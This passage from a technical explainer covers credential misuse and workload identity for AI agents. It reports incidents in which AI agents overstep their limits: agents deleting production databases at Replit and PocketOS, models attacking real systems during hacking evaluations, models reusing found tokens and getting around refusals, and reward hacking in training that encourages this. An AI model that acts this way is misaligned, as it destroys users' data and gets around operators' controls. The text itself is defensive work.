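These services usually download the issuer's public keys, which they use to check signatures, and keep a copy so that they don't have to download them for every request. After the issuer removes a compromised key from its published list, a service may continue to trust its own copy until it next downloads the list. Suppose a thief takes the signing key of the shop's issuer at 09:00 on Monday, and the issuer removes the matching public key from its list at 15:00 the same day. Three systems accept the issuer's tokens:

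| System | How it updates its copy of the key | Latest time it drops the key | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Downloads the list every hour | Monday 16:00 | 7 hours |
| Returns system | Downloads the list every 24 hours | Tuesday 15:00 | 30 hours |
| Old reporting tool | An engineer edits a configuration file, in this case at 15:00 on Thursday | Thursday 15:00 | 78 hours |

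The key was exposed for 78 hours, although the issuer acted within six. The forgotten reporting tool accounts for most of that time. An issuer can shorten the delay by telling the operators of every system that holds a copy to clear it at once, but it first needs to know which systems those are.

Dropping the key also invalidates every genuine token the issuer signed with it, so each application has to get a new token. In routine rotation, an issuer avoids this disruption by leaving the old public key on its list until the tokens signed with it have expired. After a theft, leaving the old key on the list would let the thief keep signing tokens that applications accept.

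### The Binance theft

In October 2026, an attacker stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied responsibility. Binance's incident report, published on 3 November, describes a campaign that involved three engineers, whom it calls A, B and C. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a detailed summary.

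In June, Engineer A, who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded an altered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and rotated all related credentials, but the attacker had already learned Engineer A's role and who else was on the team.

In September, someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company contacted Engineer B through a job-hunting site. During the second interview, Engineer B downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security tools did not detect. On 20 October, the attacker used Engineer B's computer to access an internal AI tool and used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineers A and C.

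Engineer A's computer contained a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On the evening of 29 October, the attacker logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a malicious script. Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the script targeted Binance's wallet-signing service, which authorises transfers. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, sent the attacker 233.46 million units of the currency XRP.

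A transaction that moves cryptocurrency must be signed with the wallet's private key. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private keys had leaked. The attacker appears to have gotten the signing service to approve the transfers without seeing the keys, much as a language model can cause an application to use a credential the model never receives. Keeping the keys secret did not protect the money once the attacker could submit requests the service would accept.

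The theft continued well after Binance knew something was wrong. In *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, Greig (2026) reported that the first transactions moved almost $400 million. Binance began investigating after an alert about the large transfers, but the attacker then took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin and made about 50 further transactions by other means. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to work out special procedures for revoking access and authorisations during the attack.

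Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours. On average, the attacker took at least $26 million a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have cost about $260 million. The transfers were uneven, so a particular delay could have cost much more or less. Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, or 45% of the total.

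The exposure formula treats r, the time of refusal, as a single moment. In practice, an organisation has to notice the theft, work out which credentials the thief has, decide to revoke them and then revoke them. Binance noticed the transfers while they were still happening, but had no ready procedure for the last step. An organisation can prepare for that step by listing who can revoke each important credential and practising the procedure.

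### What part did the AI tool play?

Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of Binance's own AI tool was new. The other steps involved an altered package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The published details support this, since a person could have carried out every step from the fake interview to the final script with techniques attackers used before language models existed.

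The AI tool may still have been important, because the attacker entered through Engineer B's computer, the deployment token was on Engineer A's, and the tool linked the two. It is unclear whether the attacker could have reached Engineer A's computer some other way, in which case the tool only saved time.

The identity the tool acted under is also not public. If it used Engineer B's own permissions, the attacker gained no authority through it beyond Engineer B's, and the main weakness was that Engineer B could affect colleagues' computers. If it used a service account with access to many employees' computers, it may have been a confused deputy, using its own authority for an attacker who had only Engineer B's. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attacker's techniques, which could mean that the attacker altered the tool and used it to deliver malicious software. In that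 case, the language model might have had no role.

These possibilities require different fixes. Narrowing Engineer B's permissions would do little about a service account with too much access, and limiting the tool's account would not help if the tool borrowed each user's permissions. Binance said it had rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with all three explanations.

Segal described the theft as the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. The Drift theft was earlier and may have affected hundreds of organisations, but the attacker used an AI product's tokens and did not need the product itself. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, which gives it a commercial interest in attacks that begin with fake interviews but has little bearing on the claim about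 AI. Readers can check that claim against the steps Binance described.

### What can logs show?

When a thief uses a valid credential, the receiving service records a successful request from a known account, so an alarm that responds to wrong passwords or refused requests does not go off. An investigator has to look for departures from the credential's normal use, mainly in where the requests come from, the order in which they arrive, and how much they retrieve or change.

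A connection's origin is often the easiest thing to check, because most services run from a small and stable set of machines. Larsen and colleagues published 20 internet addresses that the Drift attacker had used, 18 of which belonged to exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A connection from Tor would be surprising for a sales application that normally runs on its supplier's servers. The researchers also listed four labels that the attacker's software had used to identify itself, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". These labels are weaker evidence because the sender can write anything in that field, and another of the four, "Salesforce-CLI/1.0", could easily pass for a legitimate Salesforce tool.

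Checking a request's origin works less well when the attacker operates from inside the organisation. At Binance, the deployment request came from an employee's work computer, so a system that only verified that the computer belonged to Binance would have allowed it. A more specific check might have detected that someone was using Engineer A's credentials on Engineer C's computer, but colleagues who share machines or accounts would trigger the same warning.

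The sequence of requests can reveal a thief who is exploring the system. A sales application rarely needs to count every account, sales opportunity, user and support case before it retrieves anything. An investigator could compare the log of the nightly job that sends the shop's delivery notices with the program's code and find any request that was out of order. This is harder for the support assistant, because its model chooses a new sequence of calls for each ticket. An unusual sequence might come from a thief, a planted instruction or a customer with a complicated problem.

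An alarm on the number of lookups helps catch a thief who copies data quickly. Suppose the shop's assistant normally looks up between 300 and 500 orders an hour, and the shop sets the alarm at 1,000 an hour. A thief who tries to copy 10,000 orders as fast as possible will trigger it almost immediately. A thief who copies 400 an hour will stay below the limit, since the combined total never exceeds 900, and will have all 10,000 after 25 hours. A short-lived token can stop this slower theft. If the thief has only the access token from the earlier example, with 50 minutes left and no refresh token, they will get about 330 orders before it expires.

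An alarm based on volume comes too late to stop some effects. Binance's alert about large transfers was correct, but the money had already left. A limit that holds unusually large transfers for approval would have taken effect before the loss, though it would also have delayed some legitimate customers. A delayed alarm is more useful in a long data theft like the one through Drift, where the attacker spent at least ten days exporting records. It can still help prevent later exports, and it lets customers start revoking any keys in the stolen data sooner.

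An organisation also has a better chance of reconstructing a theft if it stores its logs where none of the monitored credentials can delete them. The Drift attacker deleted the records of the query jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still find out what the attacker had taken. At Binance, the attacker removed traces of the initial compromise from Engineer B's computer.

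People can notice a theft before it appears in any log, but they may have reasons not to report it. Segal pointed out that an employee who reports a suspected fake job interview has to admit to looking for another job, possibly on a company computer. Segal had no evidence that anyone at Binance stayed silent for this reason. Any delay in reporting adds to the exposure time, and Segal suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who come forward.

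## When does an AI misuse credentials without any attacker?

An AI agent can misuse a credential while trying to finish an ordinary task, even if nobody has planted an instruction or stolen the credential. The online shop's support assistant could do this in three ways. It could use its own credential to do something nobody wanted, such as deleting orders that look like duplicates. It could use someone else's credential. If the order database refuses a request, for example, the assistant might find the reporting tool's key in a configuration file and try again with that. Or it could misjudge which system a credential belongs to and clear out the live order database, thinking it is a test copy.

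Each mistake needs a different fix. The shop can prevent the first by removing the assistant's permission to delete orders, but the assistant could still use a more powerful key on the same machine. An agent with a legitimate reason to work on both test and live systems can confuse the two even when every permission is correct.

### Replit: a credential the agent already had

Replit lets people build and host software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software events business SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. He reported on X that the agent then deleted the application's production database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

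The agent already had a working connection to the database, so it did not need to look for a credential. Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one, so an agent with permission to rebuild tables during development could also delete real records. The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data.

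Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. He said it was also working on a mode that would let the agent discuss a project without changing it. Both measures limit what the agent can reach, rather than relying on an instruction it can ignore.

### PocketOS: a credential the agent found

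PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS founder Jer Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database and backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

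According to an account collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. To do this, it searched the project's code and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task.

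PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for almost anything, including deleting production volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. It also kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same request deleted them.

PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost access to recent reservations and sign-ups. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped with the recovery, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway has since changed its API to prevent similar deletions.

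The loss and the recovery are better established than the agent's reasons. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, The Verge advised caution because some of the details came from the agent's own explanation. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer, which may not describe what caused the action. The Verge also noted that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this kind of access. A review of the agent's own permissions would have missed the danger, because the agent's real reach included the permissions of every credential it could find:

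effective permissions = P(given) ∪ P(found)

P(given) is the set of actions the agent's own credentials allow, and P(found) is the set allowed by any other credentials within its reach. For PocketOS, P(found) included deleting all of the business's data.

Other models have obtained credentials in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated network to attack and open internet access. OpenAI reported that the model reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. The testers had authorised attacks only on the simulated network but had not told the model how it could use the internet. Exposed credentials also helped OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

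### Anthropic's evaluations: real systems taken for part of an exercise

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it reviewed 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the production systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that ran the exercises, had left the connection open.

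| Model | How it reached a real organisation | What it obtained | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website | Application and infrastructure credentials, and access to several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | A security company's credentials, which it used to enter more of that company's systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
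| An internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target and searched the internet for others | Access to one company's application | Realised that the system had no link to the exercise and stopped |

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying the models had believed what their prompts told them. It changed this view in September, after finding a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in transcripts its first search had missed. Anthropic now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based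 only on what they wrote.

The revision is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It had originally identified the company correctly but assumed that permission to attack the fictional target also covered the company, so telling it which systems were off limits might have prevented the intrusion. Mythos 5 would probably have needed a firmer restriction, such as a closed network connection.

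Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as imaginary.

### Why would a model overstep?

In most of these cases, the agent had run into an obstacle. PocketOS's agent hit a credential mismatch, and two of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets. A scheduled job would have stopped with an error, but developers train agents to look for a way around obstacles, which is often what makes them useful.

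Training can also reward an agent for misusing its access to get around an obstacle. OpenAI described an exercise in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a simulated social media site that offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that later drove the Hugging Face intrusion.

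Anthropic tested the connection directly by further training a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can cause overreach, though Anthropic doesn't consider it the only cause of the real incidents.

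### How often does it happen?

Developers publish some measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but several of the 2026 reports describe credential misuse without giving a rate. During internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind PocketOS's agent, Anthropic observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In a case from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, summarised by the security company NeuralTrust, the model searched hidden stores of credentials and copied access tokens between machines to restart a job.

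OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains more numbers. It compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether a model stays within its task:

| Test | What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks | Serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Workplace tasks with built-in traps | Unauthorised or harmful outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
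| Tasks with a refusal, such as "access denied" | Attempts to get around it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut | Substantial attacks on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

The replayed tasks come closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the results of any tool calls, and a monitoring model graded the behaviour. The table counts actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra had 34 such actions and Sol had 73.

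In one incident, an employee asked the AI model Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking. Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall, but the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials.

The other tests deliberately make overreach tempting, so the rates of overreach are much higher. In the last test, OpenAI placed a second copy of the answer in a separate service that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that service in more than half of the runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the result covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

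A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it detected a test, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

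In Anthropic's figures, the rate depends strongly on the situation. Its July review found intrusions in about one in 23,500 runs. In an exercise it built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

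### How much do instructions help?

The models in the Hugging Face intrusion ran without the harness or system prompt that OpenAI gives its customers. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its requests, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during hacking exercises. In preliminary experiments, the production Codex harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its baseline.

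That figure is a ratio. If the baseline were 50%, the reduced rate would be below 0.5%, or fewer than one run in 200. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

A UK AISI test better isolates the effect of instructions. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). One clearer passage made the attacks about 30 times rarer but did not eliminate them. Lemkin's code freeze was another clear instruction that an AI disregarded.

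### Frequency and the worst case

Instructions and training lower how often an agent oversteps, while permissions limit how bad the result can be. An organisation can expect roughly

n × p

incidents, where n is the number of runs and p is the chance of overreach in each one. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 tickets a month and oversteps in one of every 1,000. The shop should expect about ten incidents a month. The assumed rate is realistic for an agent with broad access, since it lies between the rates for serious misbehaviour that OpenAI measured for Astra and Sol.

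If better instructions reduce the rate to 1% of its former level, the shop can expect one incident every ten months, but the chance of at least one incident in a year is still about 70%. If the shop's business then grows a hundredfold, it can expect ten incidents a month again.

The calculation does not include the size of the loss. If the assistant's database role can delete every order, a single incident could delete them all, however rare such incidents are. PocketOS, for example, lost its database to one request. If the role is read-only, no incident can delete orders through it, though the assistant could still disclose them.

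The average can also hide clusters. All four of Opus 4.7's runs in the July disclosure attacked the same company because they had the same misleading exercise. If one kind of ticket confuses the shop's assistant, it may overstep on nearly every ticket of that kind and almost never on others, so ten expected incidents could all happen in one afternoon.

Permissions limit the worst case only if they cover everything the agent can reach and the software that enforces them works. A narrow role on the order database does not help if an administrator's key is in a folder the agent can read. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion also got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore recommends using several independent controls and not assuming that any one of them is fully reliable.

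### The cost of tight permissions

Tight permissions also block useful work. OpenAI had given some of its test environments access to the web or to software packages because the tasks required it, and that access became part of the route out of those environments. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring it uses to stop unauthorised activity can also pause legitimate work.

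A restriction can provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. An agent with fewer permissions may be refused more often, and Astra tried to get around such refusals in 19% of OpenAI's tests. If the shop narrows the assistant's database role but leaves the reporting tool's key on the same machine, the assistant has more reason to look for that key. Anthropic's advice to keep API keys outside the test environment addresses this problem by putting them out of the agent's reach.

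The objection is weak in the two deletion cases. PocketOS needed its token only to manage domains, so a token limited to domains would have worked just as well. Replit's agent did need to alter tables during development, but it could do that in a separate database.

It is much stronger when the useful action and the harmful one need the same permission. In another of the replayed tasks, an employee asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available action in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. A careful administrator could have removed most of those permissions, but the helper would still have needed permission to merge code. Unless a person had to approve each merge, it could have merged a bad change as easily as a good one.

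## How can a service prove what it is without keeping a long-lived secret?

PocketOS's agent was able to delete a database because a working token was stored in a file. A company can move such tokens into a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and releases them to approved programs. But each program then has to prove to the secrets manager that it is approved. If it uses a password, someone must store that password where the program can read it, and an agent that can read the program's files can use the password to collect every other credential. Encrypting the password doesn't help much, because the program also needs the decryption key.

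Workload identity avoids this regress by relying on the platform that starts a program. The platform already has a record of what it started and on which machine, and it can issue a credential based on that record, so the program doesn't need a stored secret. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster, Hofmann et al., 2025) describes an industry-wide move to this approach, because managing a separate secret for each program had proved complicated and error-prone.

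### From evidence to access

The process has four steps:

1. **Attestation.** A component of the platform collects evidence about the running program, such as the machine it is on, the software package it came from and the service account it started under.
2. **Issuance.** An issuer compares the evidence with rules that an administrator has set. If they match, it signs a short-lived document that contains the program's identifier.
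3. **Exchange.** The program presents the document to the system it wants to use and receives a credential for a particular service there.
4. **Renewal.** The platform replaces the document before it expires, so nobody has to remember to do it.

The evidence can be strong or weak. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines attestation broadly to cover many methods. Some systems use measurements signed by a chip in the machine, while others use the platform's own record of what it started. That record shows which program the platform launched, but not whether an intruder has altered the program since. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a low-risk program may need only one signal to get a credential, while a riskier one may need several independent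 signals.

The issuer still needs a long-lived secret, its signing key. In *Workload Identity Practices*, a later version of the 2025 document, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026) are careful to write that programs get credentials "without managing long-lived secrets directly". The organisation protects one very valuable key instead of hundreds of less valuable ones scattered through configuration files. This is usually better, since specialists can guard one key closely, but the theft of that key would do much more damage than the theft of one of the others.

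### One request, from a pod to a storage bucket

Suppose the online shop runs its support assistant on Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The assistant runs in a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops. To answer technical questions, the assistant needs to read product manuals from a storage bucket in a public cloud.

An administrator first configures the cloud to trust identity documents from the shop's cluster, and to let the service account "support-assistant" use a role that can read the bucket. The cloud downloads the cluster's public keys, so the administrator doesn't have to copy a secret from one system to the other. With plausible lifetimes, a request then goes as follows:

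1. At 09:00, Kubernetes starts the pod. The machine's Kubernetes software obtains a token for it from the cluster's control plane, the part that manages the cluster, and places the token in a file in the pod. The token's subject is the support-assistant account, its audience is the cloud's token service, and it lasts an hour.
2. At 09:05, a customer asks how to descale a coffee machine. The assistant's code sends the token to the cloud's token service.
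3. The token service checks the signature, issuer, audience, expiry and subject. It returns a credential for the bucket-reading role, which also lasts an hour.
4. The code uses this credential to request the manual. The storage service checks that the role may read the file, then sends it.
5. At about 09:48, Kubernetes replaces the token in the pod with a new one.

| Item | Source | Where it works | Valid |
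|---|---|---|---|
| Pod's identity token | The shop's cluster | The cloud's token service | 09:00 to 10:00 |
| Cloud credential | The cloud's token service | The storage service | 09:05 to 10:05 |
| Permission to read the bucket | An administrator | The storage service | Until someone removes it |

As the last row shows, only the credentials are short-lived. If the administrator had given the role permission to delete the manuals, the assistant would still have that permission next year.

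Someone who copies the pod's token at 09:00 can also keep access for almost two hours, by exchanging it just before 10:00 and using the resulting credential until almost 11:00. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, a proposal for companies that host AI agents, gives a general limit. After the company retires an agent, the agent's access can last no longer than the remaining life of its identity document plus the life of any access token already issued. Carleton's sample document lasts five minutes, so it adds little to the total.

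Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer this kind of exchange for Kubernetes. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends it over static keys partly because the cloud's log then shows which program made each request. Programs that share a static key look the same in the log.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

The pod's identity in this example depends on Kubernetes, so a program on an ordinary server would need a different kind. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives programs on different platforms the same form of identity. The support assistant's identifier might be spiffe://shop.example/support-assistant, where shop.example is the trust domain, a group of systems under one set of security policies, and support-assistant is the program.

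An identifier is only a name, so SPIFFE also defines documents that prove a program's right to use it. One is a certificate that the program uses when it opens an encrypted connection. Another is a signed token that works for anyone who holds it. A newer third type is a token tied to a cryptographic key.

SPIRE is software that issues these documents. It has a central server and a helper program on each machine, which its developers call an agent although it has nothing to do with AI. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider. When the support assistant starts, it connects to the helper through a local channel, without a password. The helper finds out from the operating system which process opened the connection, and from Kubernetes which pod that process belongs to. If these details match an entry that an administrator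 has registered, the helper gives the assistant its identity document and the matching private key.

The assistant therefore needs no existing secret to request its private key and short-lived document. The key is still sensitive, but it is replaced along with the document, so a copy is useful only briefly.

### Federation between organisations

In workload identity federation, one organisation's systems accept identity documents from another's issuer. The exchange between the shop's cluster and the cloud was an example. Federation can also replace the static key that the shop's assistant uses to call its language model. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet standards. At the June meeting recorded in its *WIMSE Interim* (2026), participants shared instructions for federation from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake. A chair of the group later noted that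 the three versions differ, so a developer who has set up one can't assume the others work the same way.

Federation only helps if the other service supports it. The shop's mail service accepts only a static API key, so the shop still has to keep one. The shop can store the key in a secrets manager and let the assistant use its workload identity to fetch it. The assistant then needs no password for the secrets manager, but a thief who copies the mail key from the assistant's memory can use it until someone revokes it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because the keys are hard to replace and don't identify who is using them. But developers can't stop using them until suppliers offer an alternative.

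### WIMSE and its work on AI agents

Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is the IETF working group trying to make these methods compatible. Its work covers identifiers, credentials and how one program proves its identity to another. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), for instance, specifies credentials that tie a program's identity to a key. The group's work was well advanced but unfinished in July 2026, when IETF slides listed seven working drafts. The draft on current industry practice was furthest along, and the credentials draft was in its last round of comments within the group.

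The draft on AI agents by Kasselman and colleagues began outside the group. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They define an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools, and they apply existing standards to it rather than inventing a protocol. They require every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and a credential with an explicit expiry time. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. Logs must include the agent's identifier, any user it was acting for, the resource, the requested action and the decision.

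By September 2026, WIMSE had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a starting point for its own document. Jeff Lombardo, a co-author, argued in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. Yaron Sheffer, another WIMSE participant, supported the work in June but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer was unsure whether an organisation could rely on WIMSE alone or would need OAuth for critical parts. A developer building a system from the draft would have the same question.

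### Tokens that only their holder can use

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied token. Binding the token to its holder can make the copy useless from the start. The holder has a private key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token:

h = H(K)

Here K is the holder's public key (or a certificate that contains it) and H is a hash function, which turns data into a short value that nobody can feasibly match with different data. The receiving service accepts the token only if the sender proves possession of the private key for a K that produces h. A thief who copies the token doesn't have that private key, and can't replace h with the hash of their own key because changing the token would invalidate the issuer's signature.

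Two internet standards do this in different places. RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS. TLS encrypts connections to secure websites, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The service receiving the token then checks that the client's certificate matches the fingerprint in the token.

RFC 9449 defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the client attaches a signed proof to the web request. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. If the support assistant sends a proof for reading ticket 88, a thief who captures it can't use it to delete the ticket or to read ticket 89. The thief might be able to repeat the original request for a short time, unless the service records the numbers and rejects repeats.

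Mutual TLS is harder to use when a proxy or load balancer sits in front of a service, as it does at many companies. The intermediary ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another, so the service doesn't see the client's certificate directly. A signed proof passes through the proxy intact, but Kasselman and colleagues warn that it isn't tied to the connection, so someone could replay it elsewhere if the receiving service doesn't check its audience, time and unique number. WIMSE is developing a similar signed proof for use between workloads.

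In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested holder-bound tokens in a small program that checks every tool call an agent makes. The program rejected a stolen token when a different workload presented it. It also resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, though random forgeries are very unlikely to pass any sound signature check. In the most informative test, which the program failed, a stolen token worked again when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi expected this and describe it as an assumption of the design. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and have not released the test program, but this failure follows from how holder binding works.

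The same condition applies to the Drift theft. If Salesforce had bound Drift's tokens to keys that Salesloft stored separately, the attacker could not have used copied tokens through Tor, but an attacker who found the keys next to the tokens could have copied both. Google's advisory doesn't explain how the attacker got the tokens, so we can't tell whether holder binding would have helped.

### Code inside the workload

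Attestation identifies a program from the outside, so it can't distinguish the code its developers wrote from code that an intruder has made it run. Anything running in the assistant's pod can obtain the assistant's identity by reading the token file or connecting to the SPIRE helper. Holder binding doesn't prevent this, since the intruder can use the private key from inside the pod.

If Cline's release job had used short-lived credentials, anyone who planted altered files in it could still have requested a publishing token, just as the job could. But that token would soon have expired, whereas Cline's actual npm token still worked eight days after Cline thought it had deleted it.

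The problem is worse when the code can obtain the identity of the whole machine. Cloud providers run an instance metadata service, which programs on a virtual machine can contact at a fixed local address to get credentials for the account attached to that machine. The shop's assistant gets its order-database credential this way, without a developer storing it. On a Kubernetes machine, dozens of pods may share the address. Unless an administrator blocks access to it, an intruder in any pod can obtain the machine's identity, which may have more permissions than the pod's own. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the agent that broke into Hugging Face did this soon after gaining a foothold.

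Podala Narasimha recommends running AI-written code in a separate sandbox with no identity token. That works for code that only calculates something. If the code needs to read the manuals itself, it must either have a credential or send its requests through another program that has one.

### Callers who can choose the audience

The token in the shop's pod names the cloud's token service as its audience, so a thief can't use it to control the cluster. But Kubernetes lets authorised callers request new tokens for a service account and specify the audience. An intruder who gains that permission can request a token that the control plane will accept.

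Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default limited each machine to requesting tokens for audiences that its pods already use or that an administrator has allowed. trackr.live points out that almost every pod has a token for the control plane, so the limit would very likely not have stopped the request made at Hugging Face. The limit also doesn't restrict which service account the machine can request a token for. Podala Narasimha recommends that administrators not let AI agents create tokens or read the cluster's stored secrets.

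### A stolen signing key

A thief who has the issuer's signing key can make new tokens with any lifetime or audience, so limiting these doesn't help. Holder binding fails too, because the thief can put the fingerprint of their own key into each token. The writer at trackr.live initially argued that separate audiences would have limited the damage from Hugging Face's stolen key, then withdrew the claim because the thief could choose the audience.

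An organisation can keep the signing key in hardware or a cloud service that signs data but never releases the key. This prevents a thief from stealing the key, but an intruder who controls the issuer can still submit false tokens for signature. trackr.live therefore proposes a separate signing program that checks each token's subject, audience and lifetime before signing it. Every token then requires an extra network call, and if the signing service stops working, no program can renew its identity.

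### A valid identity and a bad request

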